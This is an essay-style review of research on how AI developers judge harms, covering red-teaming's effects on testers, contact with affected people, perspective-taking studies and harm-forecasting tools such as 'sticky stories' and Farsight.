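This is good evidence that one worry doesn't automatically displace another, at least shortly after someone reads a few headlines. No published experiment seems to have tested developers this way. They might respond differently, because many of them have thought about catastrophic risk every week for years.

A developer can worry about both present and catastrophic harms, but an hour she spends testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is an hour she can't spend checking police reports. To test this, researchers could have half of a group of developers read about a catastrophic risk, then ask everyone to estimate several risks and divide 40 hours of work among them. If those who had read about the catastrophe gave less time to present harms but estimated them just as high as the others did, the reading would have changed their priorities but not their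 judgement of the risk.

Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). So the experts' priorities still included present harms, but the published results don't show whether developers chose differently from the other experts.

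### Who is right?

A gap between experts and the public doesn't show which group is wrong. Most survey questions can't be used to find out, because no fact makes it correct or incorrect to be, for example, "very concerned" about job losses.

Predictions are more useful because they eventually turn out true or false. By the 2040s, for example, it should be clear whether AI has reduced the number of truck drivers, as most of Pew's experts expected and most of the public did not. But Brauner and colleagues cite research in which experts forecast only slightly better than other people.

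Some of Brauner and colleagues' ten-year predictions may be settled sooner. The public rated AI independently writing scientific articles as more likely than the experts did (44 against 19 on the likelihood scale). Mills reports that in 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. A person was still involved, but the public's prediction already looks more accurate than the experts'.

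## Does red-teaming change how developers judge harm?

Some developers underestimate a harm because they have never seen it happen. Red-teaming, or deliberately provoking harmful behaviour in tests, could let them see it without leaving the office. But companies do it to find faults rather than to educate their staff, and there is very little research on how it affects participants' judgement.

### What taking part adds

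*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to US military exercises in which some soldiers played the enemy, with red standing for the Soviet Union. In AI red-teaming, a tester plays someone with bad intentions. She thinks of a possible harm, tries to get the system to produce it, records what happened and how bad it was, and starts again.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a three-day exercise at a cybersecurity conference in October 2024. Companies applied to have their AI office software tested. Two teams, drawn from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier US government pilot, tried to make the software misbehave in six categories of risk. They also judged how useful those categories were for testing.

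A developer who takes part in a red-teaming exercise, rather than just reading the report, sees the failure happen and everything that led up to it. The failure may surprise her, and in Hagtvedt and colleagues' interviews, surprises at work often prompted developers to imagine specific harms. She has also caused the output herself, and people far up the supply chain rarely feel in their ordinary work that they have caused an output.

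### The closest study of AI red-teaming

No published study seems to have measured developers' estimates of risk before and after they red-teamed an AI system. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group many Koreans look down on. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to produce stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

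In questionnaires, participants reported much more distress (d = 1.08) and negative emotion (d = 1.0) after the task than before it. Here d is the average change relative to how much the change varied between people. None of the questionnaires measured how likely or severe participants thought AI harms were. In the interviews, however, participants said dangers they had only vaguely heard about in the media had become concrete.

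That is encouraging, but the participants were volunteers from the public, many of whom wanted to learn about AI's hidden dangers. The study also had no comparison group that only read the chatbots' answers. Kim and colleagues suspect that the same insults aimed at another group would have seemed shocking but distant. They didn't test this, but if they are right, developers who look for harm to other people will learn less than these participants did.

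Participants also classed 14 answers as too ambiguous to judge, sometimes because they felt they had asked for the stereotype too directly. People can therefore find a harmful output easier to dismiss when they caused it themselves. An engineer who spends an hour coaxing a false confession out of a report-writing tool may decide that the tool would never produce one without coaxing.

Several others made the opposite mistake and concluded from the chatbots' offensive answers that people probably held such views in private. The answers were poor evidence of what people think, because the testers had asked for offensive ones.

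Red-teaming, like a list of incidents, shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Suppose a tool that drafts reports from recordings of suspects inserts a false confession into 2 of every 10,000 reports in ordinary use. A tester picks 20 noisy recordings in which the suspect keeps saying "yeah", and 5 of the drafts contain a false confession. She has learned something valuable about when the tool fails, but her 25 per cent failure rate is 1,250 times the rate in ordinary use.

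### Security exercises for software developers

Software companies have been giving developers hands-on security training for much longer. *CyberSecurity Challenges for Software Developer Awareness Training in Industrial Environments* (Gasiba, Lechner and Pinto-Albuquerque, 2021) describes a one-day game in which programmers compete to solve problems about insecure code. More than 200 people played it at 13 events in Germany, China, Turkey and online. A survey at some of the later events asked whether players now understood the possible consequences of a security breach. Nobody had asked them before the game, so their answers can't show that it taught them this.

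*CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021) reports on 81 players from industry and 14 from universities. Players rated purely defensive tasks better for raising awareness than a mixture of attack and defence. These ratings are opinions rather than test results, but they don't support the idea that playing the attacker teaches developers the most.

Two studies followed developers after outside experts had tested their product's security by attacking it. Türpe, Kocksch and Poller (2016), in *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?*, spent a year studying the aftermath of one such test at a major software vendor. The test made developers more aware of security, but it was difficult to change their work lastingly without, for example, someone in the organisation to represent security. In Poller, Kocksch and colleagues' *Can security become a routine?* (2017), the developers also received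 training. They came to understand security better and dealt with the reported weaknesses, but kept developing new features the same way as before. Although they agreed that something needed to change, they defended the structure that prevented it.

In both studies, developers learned about a problem and mostly carried on as before, as we would expect if they lacked time or authority rather than information. But consultants ran the attacks, so neither study shows what happens when developers run them themselves.

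Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating Software Security*, had better results with workshops for 88 developers in eight organisations. In about five hours, the developers played a game about choosing security improvements, listed who might harm whom, and how, in their own project, and worked out how preventing that harm would benefit the business. Interviews before the workshops and about three months later suggested that teams had become better at getting product managers to take security seriously. The workshops seemed to work best for groups with little security expertise. *Interventions for long-term software security*, an earlier study of three organisations by Weir, Becker and colleagues, found that the improvement lasted at least until interviews twelve months later.

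In the 2022 workshops, developers stuck coloured dots on the threats they considered most likely and most damaging, which is close to a risk judgement. But they voted only once, and nobody checked the votes against what later happened. The study also had no control group, and the two researchers who rated the interviews agreed poorly until they had compared notes.

Security exercises probably make developers more aware of problems and may change how they work if managers are involved. None of these studies measured whether developers got better at estimating how often something goes wrong.

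### Harmful text without a harmed person

Red-teaming could fail to improve developers' judgement partly because the harm testers see is simulated. They therefore learn more about how a harm could arise than about how severe it would be. For example, an engineer might get a police tool to produce a false confession from a staged recording. She learns how the tool fails, but nobody is arrested, so she does not learn whether a tired officer would notice the error or how long a suspect might spend in a cell because of it.

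People react to simulated victims. Pendse and colleagues describe a repeat of Milgram's experiment in virtual reality, in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and showed weaker signs when she communicated only by text. Developers who test a text-based system may therefore feel uneasy about what it produces, but that doesn't mean they can estimate how much its output would hurt someone.

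### Getting used to it

Red-teaming could also dull testers' reactions to harm. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants in which people judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it several times.

Pillai, Fazio and Effron studied repetition in daily life in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. For 15 days, they texted news headlines to 607 Americans, including invented ones about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. The next day, participants rated eight of the invented headlines they had already seen and eight new ones on scales from 0 to 100.

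| Average rating | New headlines | Repeated headlines |
|---|---|---|
| How unethical the behaviour was | 80.85 | 79.40 |
| How true the headline seemed | 47.33 | 51.12 |

Reading about a misdeed repeatedly made people judge it slightly less unethical (d = 0.12), an effect about half the size of that in similar laboratory experiments. People also felt less angry about these misdeeds, which statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the effect. Each further repetition made less difference than the one before. According to the fitted curve, someone who had seen a headline 16 times would rate the behaviour it described about 2.2 points less unethical than someone seeing it for the first time.

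Repetition also made the headlines seem truer and the behaviour less unusual. If red-teamers respond the same way, they may come to care less about a harm while overestimating how common it is.

In one of the five experiments in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025), participants learned that each repeated misdeed had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled their feelings, but it no longer made them more lenient. Testers might likewise keep their standards, even after an output had stopped upsetting them, if they regularly heard that other people found it unacceptable.

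Participants read the same few headlines about other people's misdeeds again and again, whereas a red-teamer sees many different outputs and helps to produce them. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to extend to varied descriptions of one misdeed, but haven't tested this. Dulling is probably a minor concern for a developer who red-teams for a day or two, but it matters more for people who do the work full-time.

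### The strain on testers

Red-teaming may harm the people who do it. Pendse and colleagues call it "interactional labor" because testers help create disturbing material rather than just look at it. Testers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and, like some drone crews, moral injury. These reports come from earlier interviews and press articles, so they don't show how common the problems are. However, red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was little empirical research on the psychological effects, and that volunteers and crowdworkers get only the support that organisers choose to provide.

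Pendse and colleagues propose borrowing protections for red-teamers from four professions with similar work. Like red-teamers, actors play unpleasant characters, mental-health professionals have to come to terms with their part in possible harm, conflict photographers document terrible things, and content moderators repeatedly review harmful material. Some of the protections are for individuals, but Pendse and colleagues argue that employers are responsible for this hazard, as they are for other workplace hazards. They cite OpenAI's guidance on external red-teaming, which recommends mental-health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

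Kim and colleagues used such protections in their study. They screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched participants for distress, let them stop at any time, and followed the task with a breathing exercise and a debriefing. Even so, five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

Having many developers red-team for short periods, instead of a few doing it full-time, might reduce the strain on each person. It would also let more of the people who build a system see it fail. But occasional testers have less practice and will probably miss more faults, so a company would still need specialists.

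### When somebody else does the testing

Red-teaming can't change a developer's judgement much if she doesn't take part in it. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, including in-house and outsourced testers, engineers who tested as part of their job, product managers and university researchers. Where contractors do the testing, the developer is in much the same position as the programmers Türpe and Poller studied, who learned about their product's weaknesses from consultants. Pendse and colleagues add that companies often encourage or require testers to keep discoveries confidential. An engineer who builds on another company's general model may never hear what that company's testers found.

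But outsiders can find risks that developers miss. Kim and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. A company could have developers and outside experts test together, so that the experts suggest what to look for and the developers see the results themselves.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though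 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These arrangements bring evaluators closer to developers without bringing either group closer to the people affected. A METR employee working at Anthropic, for example, is no closer to a police station in Colorado than Anthropic's own staff are. Evaluators may also focus on other dangers. The outside tests OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered areas such as deception, long-running autonomous work and cyberattacks. Distance matters less for a danger like losing control of a model, because that would harm developers too.

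The main benefit is probably that evaluators who can publish bad news make it harder for a company to ignore a problem, which helps when developers know about a harm but can't get anyone to act. Information might also reach developers more directly if they can watch a test at the next desk instead of waiting for a summary. But if developers and evaluators don't work together, developers may come to feel that safety is METR's job and displace responsibility onto the evaluators, as others displace it onto customers.

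### A trial that could answer the question

A trial could compare taking part in red-teaming with reading about it. It would need about 300 developers with no red-teaming experience, drawn from several companies. The organisers would randomly assign them to three equal groups, and each group would spend half a day on its task.

| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Testers | Red-team a product that is already in use |
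| Readers | Study the complete record of one tester's session and summarise it |
| Controls | Test the same product for speed |

Each reader would see exactly what one tester saw, so a difference between those two groups would come from taking part, not from the information. A difference between readers and controls would show the effect of the information alone. With 100 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.4 between any two groups. Detecting a difference as small as d = 0.12 would take about 1,100 people per group, so a trial of this size could not settle whether repetition dulls reactions.

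The organisers would mainly ask participants to estimate how often particular harms occur in 10,000 ordinary uses, with a prize for accuracy. For a report-writing tool, they could find the true rates by running it on 50,000 stored recordings and having people check the passages that software flags as suspicious. They should choose harms that occur at least once in 1,000 reports, so that they have about 50 or more cases of each to count. One of those harms should be one the testers had not looked for, to show whether they had become better at judging risk in general or had only learned about one fault.

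Developers would answer the trial's questions before the exercise, the day after and three months later. Two recent studies offer models for this approach. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly assigned people to read about different AI failures and asked how likely each was to happen. *RiskLens* (2026) had participants draw diagrams of how they would assess a product's risks, before and after using a tool that showed them relevant incidents. Researchers should also ask developers how long a wrongly accused person would spend in custody, who should fix the fault, and how distressed they feel. Company records could show how much time each developer spent on fixes over the three months.

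If testers' estimates were no more accurate than readers', companies could improve judgement more cheaply by circulating full records of red-teaming sessions. If testers gave the same estimates as readers but spent more time on fixes, taking part would have made them more willing to act without changing how they judge the risk. Testers might also overestimate the harms they had provoked, in which case companies should give them usage data as soon as the exercise ends.

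## Does working with affected people change developers' judgement?

A red-teamer sees a system fail but doesn't meet anyone the failure hurts. Field exposure, meaning time a developer spends with affected people or where people use a system, could fill that gap. Suppose an engineer on Draft One spends an afternoon with a man whose "yeah" the program wrongly reported as a confession. She might work harder on the fault afterwards, or she might just feel sorry for him. She might also learn that he spent two nights in a cell before anyone compared the report with the recording.

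Only new knowledge can correct a developer's mistaken judgement of risk. Extra effort is useful if she already knows what needs fixing, and sympathy may be a good reason to fix it, but she cannot learn from either how often the fault occurs or how much damage it does. Most experiments on contact with affected people have measured effort or sympathy.

### Fundraisers who met a student

*Impact and the art of motivation maintenance* (Grant, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) studied 39 paid callers who phoned a university's former students to ask for donations. Some of the money went to scholarships, but the callers did not meet the recipients as part of their job. Seventeen callers read a letter from a scholarship student and then talked with him for about five minutes. Another 12 read the letter and discussed it among themselves, and 10 did neither. The university's records covered one week shortly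 before the meeting and one week a month after it.

| Group | Minutes on the phone, before and after | Money raised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108 and 261 | $186 and $503 |
| Read his letter only | 143 and 147 | $252 and $254 |
| Neither | 120 and 179 | $232 and $261 |

These effects are very large for a five-minute conversation, and there are reasons to doubt their size. The callers who met the student were those who happened to be working when he was available, and they started with the lowest average figures. They also all met the same student, who may have been unusually likeable. Grant later reported similar gains among fundraisers for a public university, but that study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups were not assigned purely at random.

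Two laboratory experiments support the basic result. In one, 30 students edited a stranger's job application letters. Those who had just made small talk with him worked for 31 minutes on average, compared with 24 for those who had not met him. In the other, with 122 students, he stood at the door without speaking or smiling. The effect of seeing him depended on whether the students had read that he needed a job to stay in college or wanted extra spending money.

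The callers met a student who was grateful for their work, whereas a developer might meet someone her work has hurt. Grant and colleagues point to earlier research in which hostile contact with clients or patients left workers exhausted and less motivated. The callers also learned little that could inform their judgement, since they mostly asked the student about his classes and plans. They may have worked more than twice as long without having any better idea of how many students depended on the scholarships.

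### Cooks who could see their customers

Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, put a tablet in a university kitchen and another at the counter where customers ordered. A silent video link let the cooks see the customers, the customers see the cooks, or both. Over two weeks, 328 customers rated their food from 1 to 7, and an assistant timed 589 orders.

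| Who could see whom | Satisfaction with the food | Preparation time compared with no video |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.68 | – |
| Customers saw cooks | 4.87 | no clear difference |
| Cooks saw customers | 5.15 | 16% longer |
| Both | 5.49 | 13% shorter |

The third row is the most informative because the customers in that condition didn't know that the cooks could see them. Their higher ratings suggest that the food itself was better. The published version, *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, gives larger improvements when customers and cooks could see each other, with quality up 22.2 per cent and preparation times down 19.2 per cent. But whole days were assigned to one condition or another, and only two sets of cooks took part, so an unusually good or bad day could have influenced the results.

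Cooks were less likely to overcook the food when they and their customers could see each other over video on tablets. They presumably already knew how to cook the food, so the video probably changed how much care they took. In a laboratory follow-up, people who could see the customer felt more appreciated and were willing to work harder. These results are a good reason to let staff see the people they serve, but they don't show that contact corrects mistaken beliefs.

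### Photographs and conversations

Radiologists resemble developers more closely, because they make judgements about people they rarely meet. In *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) added photographs of patients to their CT scans. All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy and read the scans more carefully. Three months later, they re-read 30 scans without the photographs. Each contained an incidental finding, an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. In 80 per cent of cases, they did not report the finding the second time.

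This result is less impressive than it sounds because only scans with a finding went back to the radiologists. The second reading could match the first or fall short of it, but not exceed it. If a radiologist mentions a harmless cyst half the time, with or without a photograph, half of those cysts will be missing from the second set of reports. The number of scans is also uncertain. RSNA's *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from the radiology society that hosted the talk, also gives a figure of about 80 per cent, but for 81 scans.

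AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008) describes a better comparison, in which Turner randomly assigned 96 examinations to different orders of reading. Radiologists wrote more when they had a photograph, whether at the first reading (55 words against 49 without) or the second (62 against 42). They also noted an average of 4.0 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.7 without. But nobody checked whether the extra findings were correct or mattered to the patient, and a harmless finding can lead to unnecessary tests.

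Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and later research has had mixed results. *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (2024) analysed 60,543 reports on head and neck scans. When the patient's file displayed a photograph, the odds that the radiologist recommended further imaging were 15 per cent lower, whereas in the 2008 study photographs had led to more recommendations. The two studies counted different kinds of recommendation, and the later one did not randomise which patients had photographs. In *Impact of Patient Photographs on Radiologists' Visual Search of Chest Radiographs* (2016), ten radiologists spent no longer on each case when there was a photograph, and they looked at it instead of at part of the X-ray.

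Sympathy can also be uneven. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* asks whether doctors would take more care over some patients than others because of how they look. A developer who meets two affected people might also take more care over one than the other for this reason.

Photographs of patients seem most useful when they contain information relevant to the task. *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* describes a preliminary study in which photographs made radiologists more accurate at checking the position of tubes and lines in a patient's chest. A photograph can show where a tube enters the body, so it helps even a radiologist who feels nothing for the patient.

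Talking to patients can give radiologists information that referring doctors leave out. In *Direct communication between radiologists and patients improves the quality of imaging reports* (2021), two radiologists drafted reports on 122 patients' MRI scans using what the referring doctors had told them. One of them then talked with each patient for about three minutes. They changed 52 of the reports (43 per cent) and considered 17 of the changes highly relevant, or about one for every 20 minutes of conversation. They made 50 of the 52 changes because the referring doctor had left out clinical information.

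The study had no comparison group, and a second look at a scan might change some reports without any conversation. The radiologists also rated the importance of their own changes. Even so, they attributed nearly all the changes to a fact they had been missing, which is the best evidence here that brief contact can improve professionals' judgement as well as their effort.

### Imagining and asking

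Imagining affected people's point of view is easier than meeting them. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, asked 336 people whether imagining another person's point of view would help someone understand that person, and about two-thirds expected it to. But in 25 experiments on tasks such as recognising emotions, spotting lies and guessing a partner's tastes, the researchers found no consistent evidence that it made people more accurate.

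Their last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

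| Instruction | Correct predictions out of 20 | Number they thought were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Use any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagine the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Ask about half the statements | 6.4 and 7.4 (two groups) | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Ask about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would give about 2.9 correct predictions. The difference between 4.9 and 4.0 could be due to chance, but people who had imagined their partner's day were also further from the truth on average, by a statistically significant margin. They didn't know that the exercise hadn't helped. These couples had been together for ten years on average, while an engineer who imagines the life of a suspect she has never met has much less to go on.

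The groups that asked about half the statements did better than those that asked about none and worse than those that asked about all of them. The statements were largely unrelated, so an answer to one revealed little about the others. A field visit probably has the same limitation. An engineer who asks a man about his arrest may learn nothing about how the report affected his job unless she asks about that too.

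People can also tell her only what they know. The man can say how long he spent in custody and whether anyone believed him when he disputed the report, which should improve her estimate of severity. She still needs usage data to estimate how often it happens.

Physically imitating someone else's situation can be misleading too. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015), in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*, studied simulations of blindness, which trainers often use to prepare teachers and other professionals. According to Lock, in *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help*, some of the more than 100 students who took part wore blindfolds while they sorted coins or filled a glass from a jug. Afterwards, these students thought blind people less capable of working and living independently than the other students did.

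The blindfolded students had experienced the first few minutes of blindness, without the skills that blind people learn over years. Silverman, who is blind, adds that many of her difficulties come from things like badly designed websites. Developers who test their websites in a blindfold may therefore overestimate how hard it is to be blind and pay too little attention to the faults in their own designs.

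In *Crip for a day* (2017), students simulated dyslexia, deafness and other impairments. Afterwards they felt more concern for disabled people, but their attitudes to interacting with them did not improve, and they were no more likely to volunteer to make their campus accessible.

### From one person to a group

A developer who learns a lot from one affected person may not apply that to other affected people. Prejudice researchers have tested this kind of generalization more thoroughly than researchers in any other field, by randomly assigning people to spend time with members of another group. Paluck, Green and Green (2019) reviewed 27 such experiments that measured the results after a delay. Contact usually reduced prejudice, but the effects were much weaker for ethnic and racial prejudice.

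*Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2024) reports that intergroup contact had an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, but the least precise studies had the largest effects, which is a sign of publication bias. The three studies with analysis plans fixed in advance averaged only 0.016 standard deviations.

Lowe then collected 34 experiments whose researchers had registered their plans before analysing the results. They covered 35,391 people in 20 countries, and the contact ranged from a few minutes on a doorstep to more than a thousand hours in Norwegian military training. The average effect was about 0.05 standard deviations, which would put the average person who had contact above 52 per cent of those who had none. Contact changed people's feelings and behaviour towards the individuals they met more than towards the group as a whole.

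Prejudice differs from risk judgement, since a developer who isn't prejudiced against suspects can still underestimate the harm a false report does to them. But if the same pattern holds for risk judgement, an engineer who has met one wrongly accused man may think of him often without changing her assumptions about the other people her product affects.

Another problem is that affected people disagree. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people rate social media comments. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that conservative raters and those with more racist beliefs were less likely to see anti-Black language as toxic, but more likely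 to see African American English as toxic. People wrote these comments, but companies use the same kinds of ratings to help decide what an AI system may say.

If 30 per cent of a group would find a chatbot's answer harmful, a developer who asks one member at random has a 70 per cent chance of hearing no objection. If she asks ten, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Ten volunteers who share the same outlook would be much less useful.

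### Contact in AI development

The evidence from AI development itself comes mainly from interviews. For example, developers told Hagtvedt and colleagues, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel, how meeting users had changed their priorities or plans. These developers had learned something, but people are more likely to remember a visit that changed their plans than one that didn't, so interviews may overstate how often visits have this effect. The interviews also don't show whether the developers' predictions of harm became more accurate.

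Some AI companies go further and place engineers, known as forward-deployed engineers, with a customer for weeks or months. These engineers see the product used on real data, including noisy recordings that a laboratory test might leave out. An engineer at a police station could watch officers edit drafts, which would help her estimate how many false confessions remain in the final report. She still wouldn't see what happened to the suspect afterwards, so the placement is more likely to improve her estimate of how likely harm is than of how severe it is.

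Panels of affected people could help developers judge the severity of harms. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for their scale. Someone who has spent two nights in a cell or lost a job because of a false report could help developers build a better one.

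Yu and colleagues also found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks tested only for risks their designers had defined in advance. They recommend participatory design, in which people from outside the company help to shape the test, because outsiders may point out harms that developers would miss. They also warn that the people who rate a system's answers may come disproportionately from some groups, which favours those groups' views. Both points are sensible, but Yu and colleagues don't test whether outsiders change what developers believe.

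A company that already sends engineers to customers could cheaply test whether the visits change their judgement. It could randomly choose who goes first, then ask all the engineers to estimate several harm rates before the first group leaves and again after it returns. Those still waiting to go would be the comparison group. If the returning engineers' estimates had become more accurate only for faults their hosts had mentioned, the company would know that it mattered whom they visited.

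### Customers, vivid cases and wasted time

In the dining hall, the person who ordered the food also ate it, but with AI, the customer is often not the person who is harmed. If contact mainly makes people work harder for those they meet, Axon's ride-alongs with police officers could even lead its engineers to give a smaller share of their attention to suspects' problems.

Developers have reason to keep visiting customers, who know a lot about how a product fails, but also to choose their hosts carefully. Axon also consulted public defenders, who represent people accused of crimes and see many disputed reports. But people who speak for others can be wrong about what those people want. The anti-trafficking practitioners in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study supported collecting workers' photographs, but nobody seems to have asked the workers.

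Finding the right people is also difficult. If 2 reports in 10,000 contain a false confession, a panel of 12 people picked at random from those described in reports has about a 0.2 per cent chance of including anyone from a report with a false confession. A company would have to look specifically for people the tool had harmed.

Such cases can then draw developers' attention away from less dramatic ones. Suppose that, in 10,000 reports, 2 false confessions each keep someone in custody for 48 hours, while 100 wrong arrest times each delay a release by 3 hours. The false confessions add 96 hours in custody and the wrong times add 300. An engineer who has met a man falsely reported to have confessed may well fix the false confessions first, though they are the smaller problem.

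She can guard against this by looking at the numbers before the visit and using the meeting to learn what each type of error does to people. A vivid case may still improve her estimate if the harm is so rare that she had assumed it never happened. An affected person or a defence lawyer could also explain serious consequences that hours in custody don't measure, such as a false confession that leads to a conviction.

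Consultation also takes people's time, and it may change nothing. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that projects mostly asked participants for their views and seldom gave them a say in the main decisions. Participants may also have to relive something painful, as when Kim and colleagues' volunteers provoked chatbots into insulting them.

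Paying participants makes up for part of the burden on them. A company can also consult them while the design can still change, give developers who attend the sessions authority to change it, and tell participants afterwards what it changed and why. If the company has already settled the design and the launch date, it would do better to spend the money checking a few thousand reports against the recordings.

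## Can stories and harm-forecasting tools take the place of contact?

Meeting affected people takes time, and the people a product has harmed are hard to find. A story takes little effort to produce, and a company can show it to every developer. However, the radiologists who talked with patients changed their reports mainly because they learned facts they had been missing, and a story invented by a language model can't supply facts about a real person. It could still alert a developer to a harm she had never considered, which she could then investigate.

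### Stories about a developer's own product

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, tried this with people who saw little point in responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, safety and similar issues. The researchers had first spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation whose governance team offered templates, training and coaching, which the data scientists mostly ignored. When asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none. The researchers suspected that news coverage of racist and sexist algorithms had led people to think RAI was irrelevant to products that didn't involve race or gender.

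They therefore built a program to write "sticky stories" about harm from the developer's own product. The stories should be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs gives the accessible lift low priority because David is the only employee who uses it. The software postpones the lift's maintenance, and the lift breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting, trapping David for hours.

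To get such a story, the developer describes her product. A language model then lists people the product could affect, including some she would probably overlook, such as producers whose income depends on which films a recommender shows. The program writes a story for each combination of person and type of harm, then writes new ones, using the first set as examples of what to avoid. It groups similar stories, draws from the smallest groups to find unusual ones, adds detail, and picks the two with the greatest harm.

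The baseline stories came from a single request to the same model and were about as long as the sticky ones. A language model judged all 120 sticky stories to be concrete, but only 2 of the 120 baseline stories. It also found 78 per cent of the sticky stories surprising, compared with 35 per cent of the baseline stories. The baseline stories were slightly more relevant. The study therefore compares vivid stories with rather bland ones.

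Most of the 29 practitioners who took part were not already advocates of responsible AI. Each worked through two fairness questions about one of their own projects, the first without stories and the second with them. The published averages imply that 16 people read sticky stories and 13 read baseline ones.

| Average per person | Baseline group, without and with stories | Sticky group, without and with stories |
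|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 and 8.3 | 5.4 and 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 and 1.31 | 1.31 and 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Sticky stories tripled the time people spent and led them to list one more harm on average. One participant's first four harms all concerned unfair access to resources or opportunities, and the participant then added one about the product working less well for some people. Another, who worked on code generation, called a story "very implausible" but conceded that a model could be biased towards English.

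The greater variety is partly a result of the design. The program assigns each story a type of harm from a list based partly on an existing classification, and the researchers used that same classification to count the categories participants came up with. Someone who only wrote down what the sticky stories described would have scored well on variety. Participants also thought aloud in front of a researcher, which probably made them try harder than they would at work.

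Two months later, the researchers asked participants whether they had done anything as a result. The 2026 version of *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* reports that nine of the 29 replied. All six respondents who had read sticky stories reported changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking data before training a model on it. Of the three who had read baseline stories, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and one had plans but had not yet acted on them.

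Nobody checked these accounts, and people who had done something had more reason to reply. But if the accounts are accurate, at least six of the 16 people who read sticky stories changed how they work after a session of about an hour, which is a good result.

### When a conference asked for impact statements

An earlier approach was to ask researchers to think about harm. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to describe possible harmful uses of their work and what would happen if it failed. For *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) read early versions of 35 accepted papers.

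Many authors treated ethics as the responsibility of practitioners and users. One paper said that its impact, good or bad, "depends on the motivation of the users". Some authors presented technical progress as a benefit in itself, or suggested that theoretical work was exempt from ethical questions. Others were more thoughtful, and one paper considered the crowdworkers who label data for AI systems.

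Boyarskaya and colleagues suspect that researchers often fail to foresee harm because they can't imagine it, but they don't report how many papers made each kind of statement. Another possible explanation is that researchers left out harms they could imagine because they wanted reviewers to accept their papers. A tool that helps people think of harms would do little to prevent that.

### Warnings beside the prompt

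Farsight, a tool from Google, gives developers examples of possible harms to react to, so they don't have to start from scratch. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, which is designed for people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model. A symbol beside the prompt warns of possible risks. Clicking it brings up news reports about similar applications, along with possible uses and harms generated by a language model. Developers can also explore the uses and harms as a tree, which links each use to the people it affects and the harms they might suffer, and can add or delete branches. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

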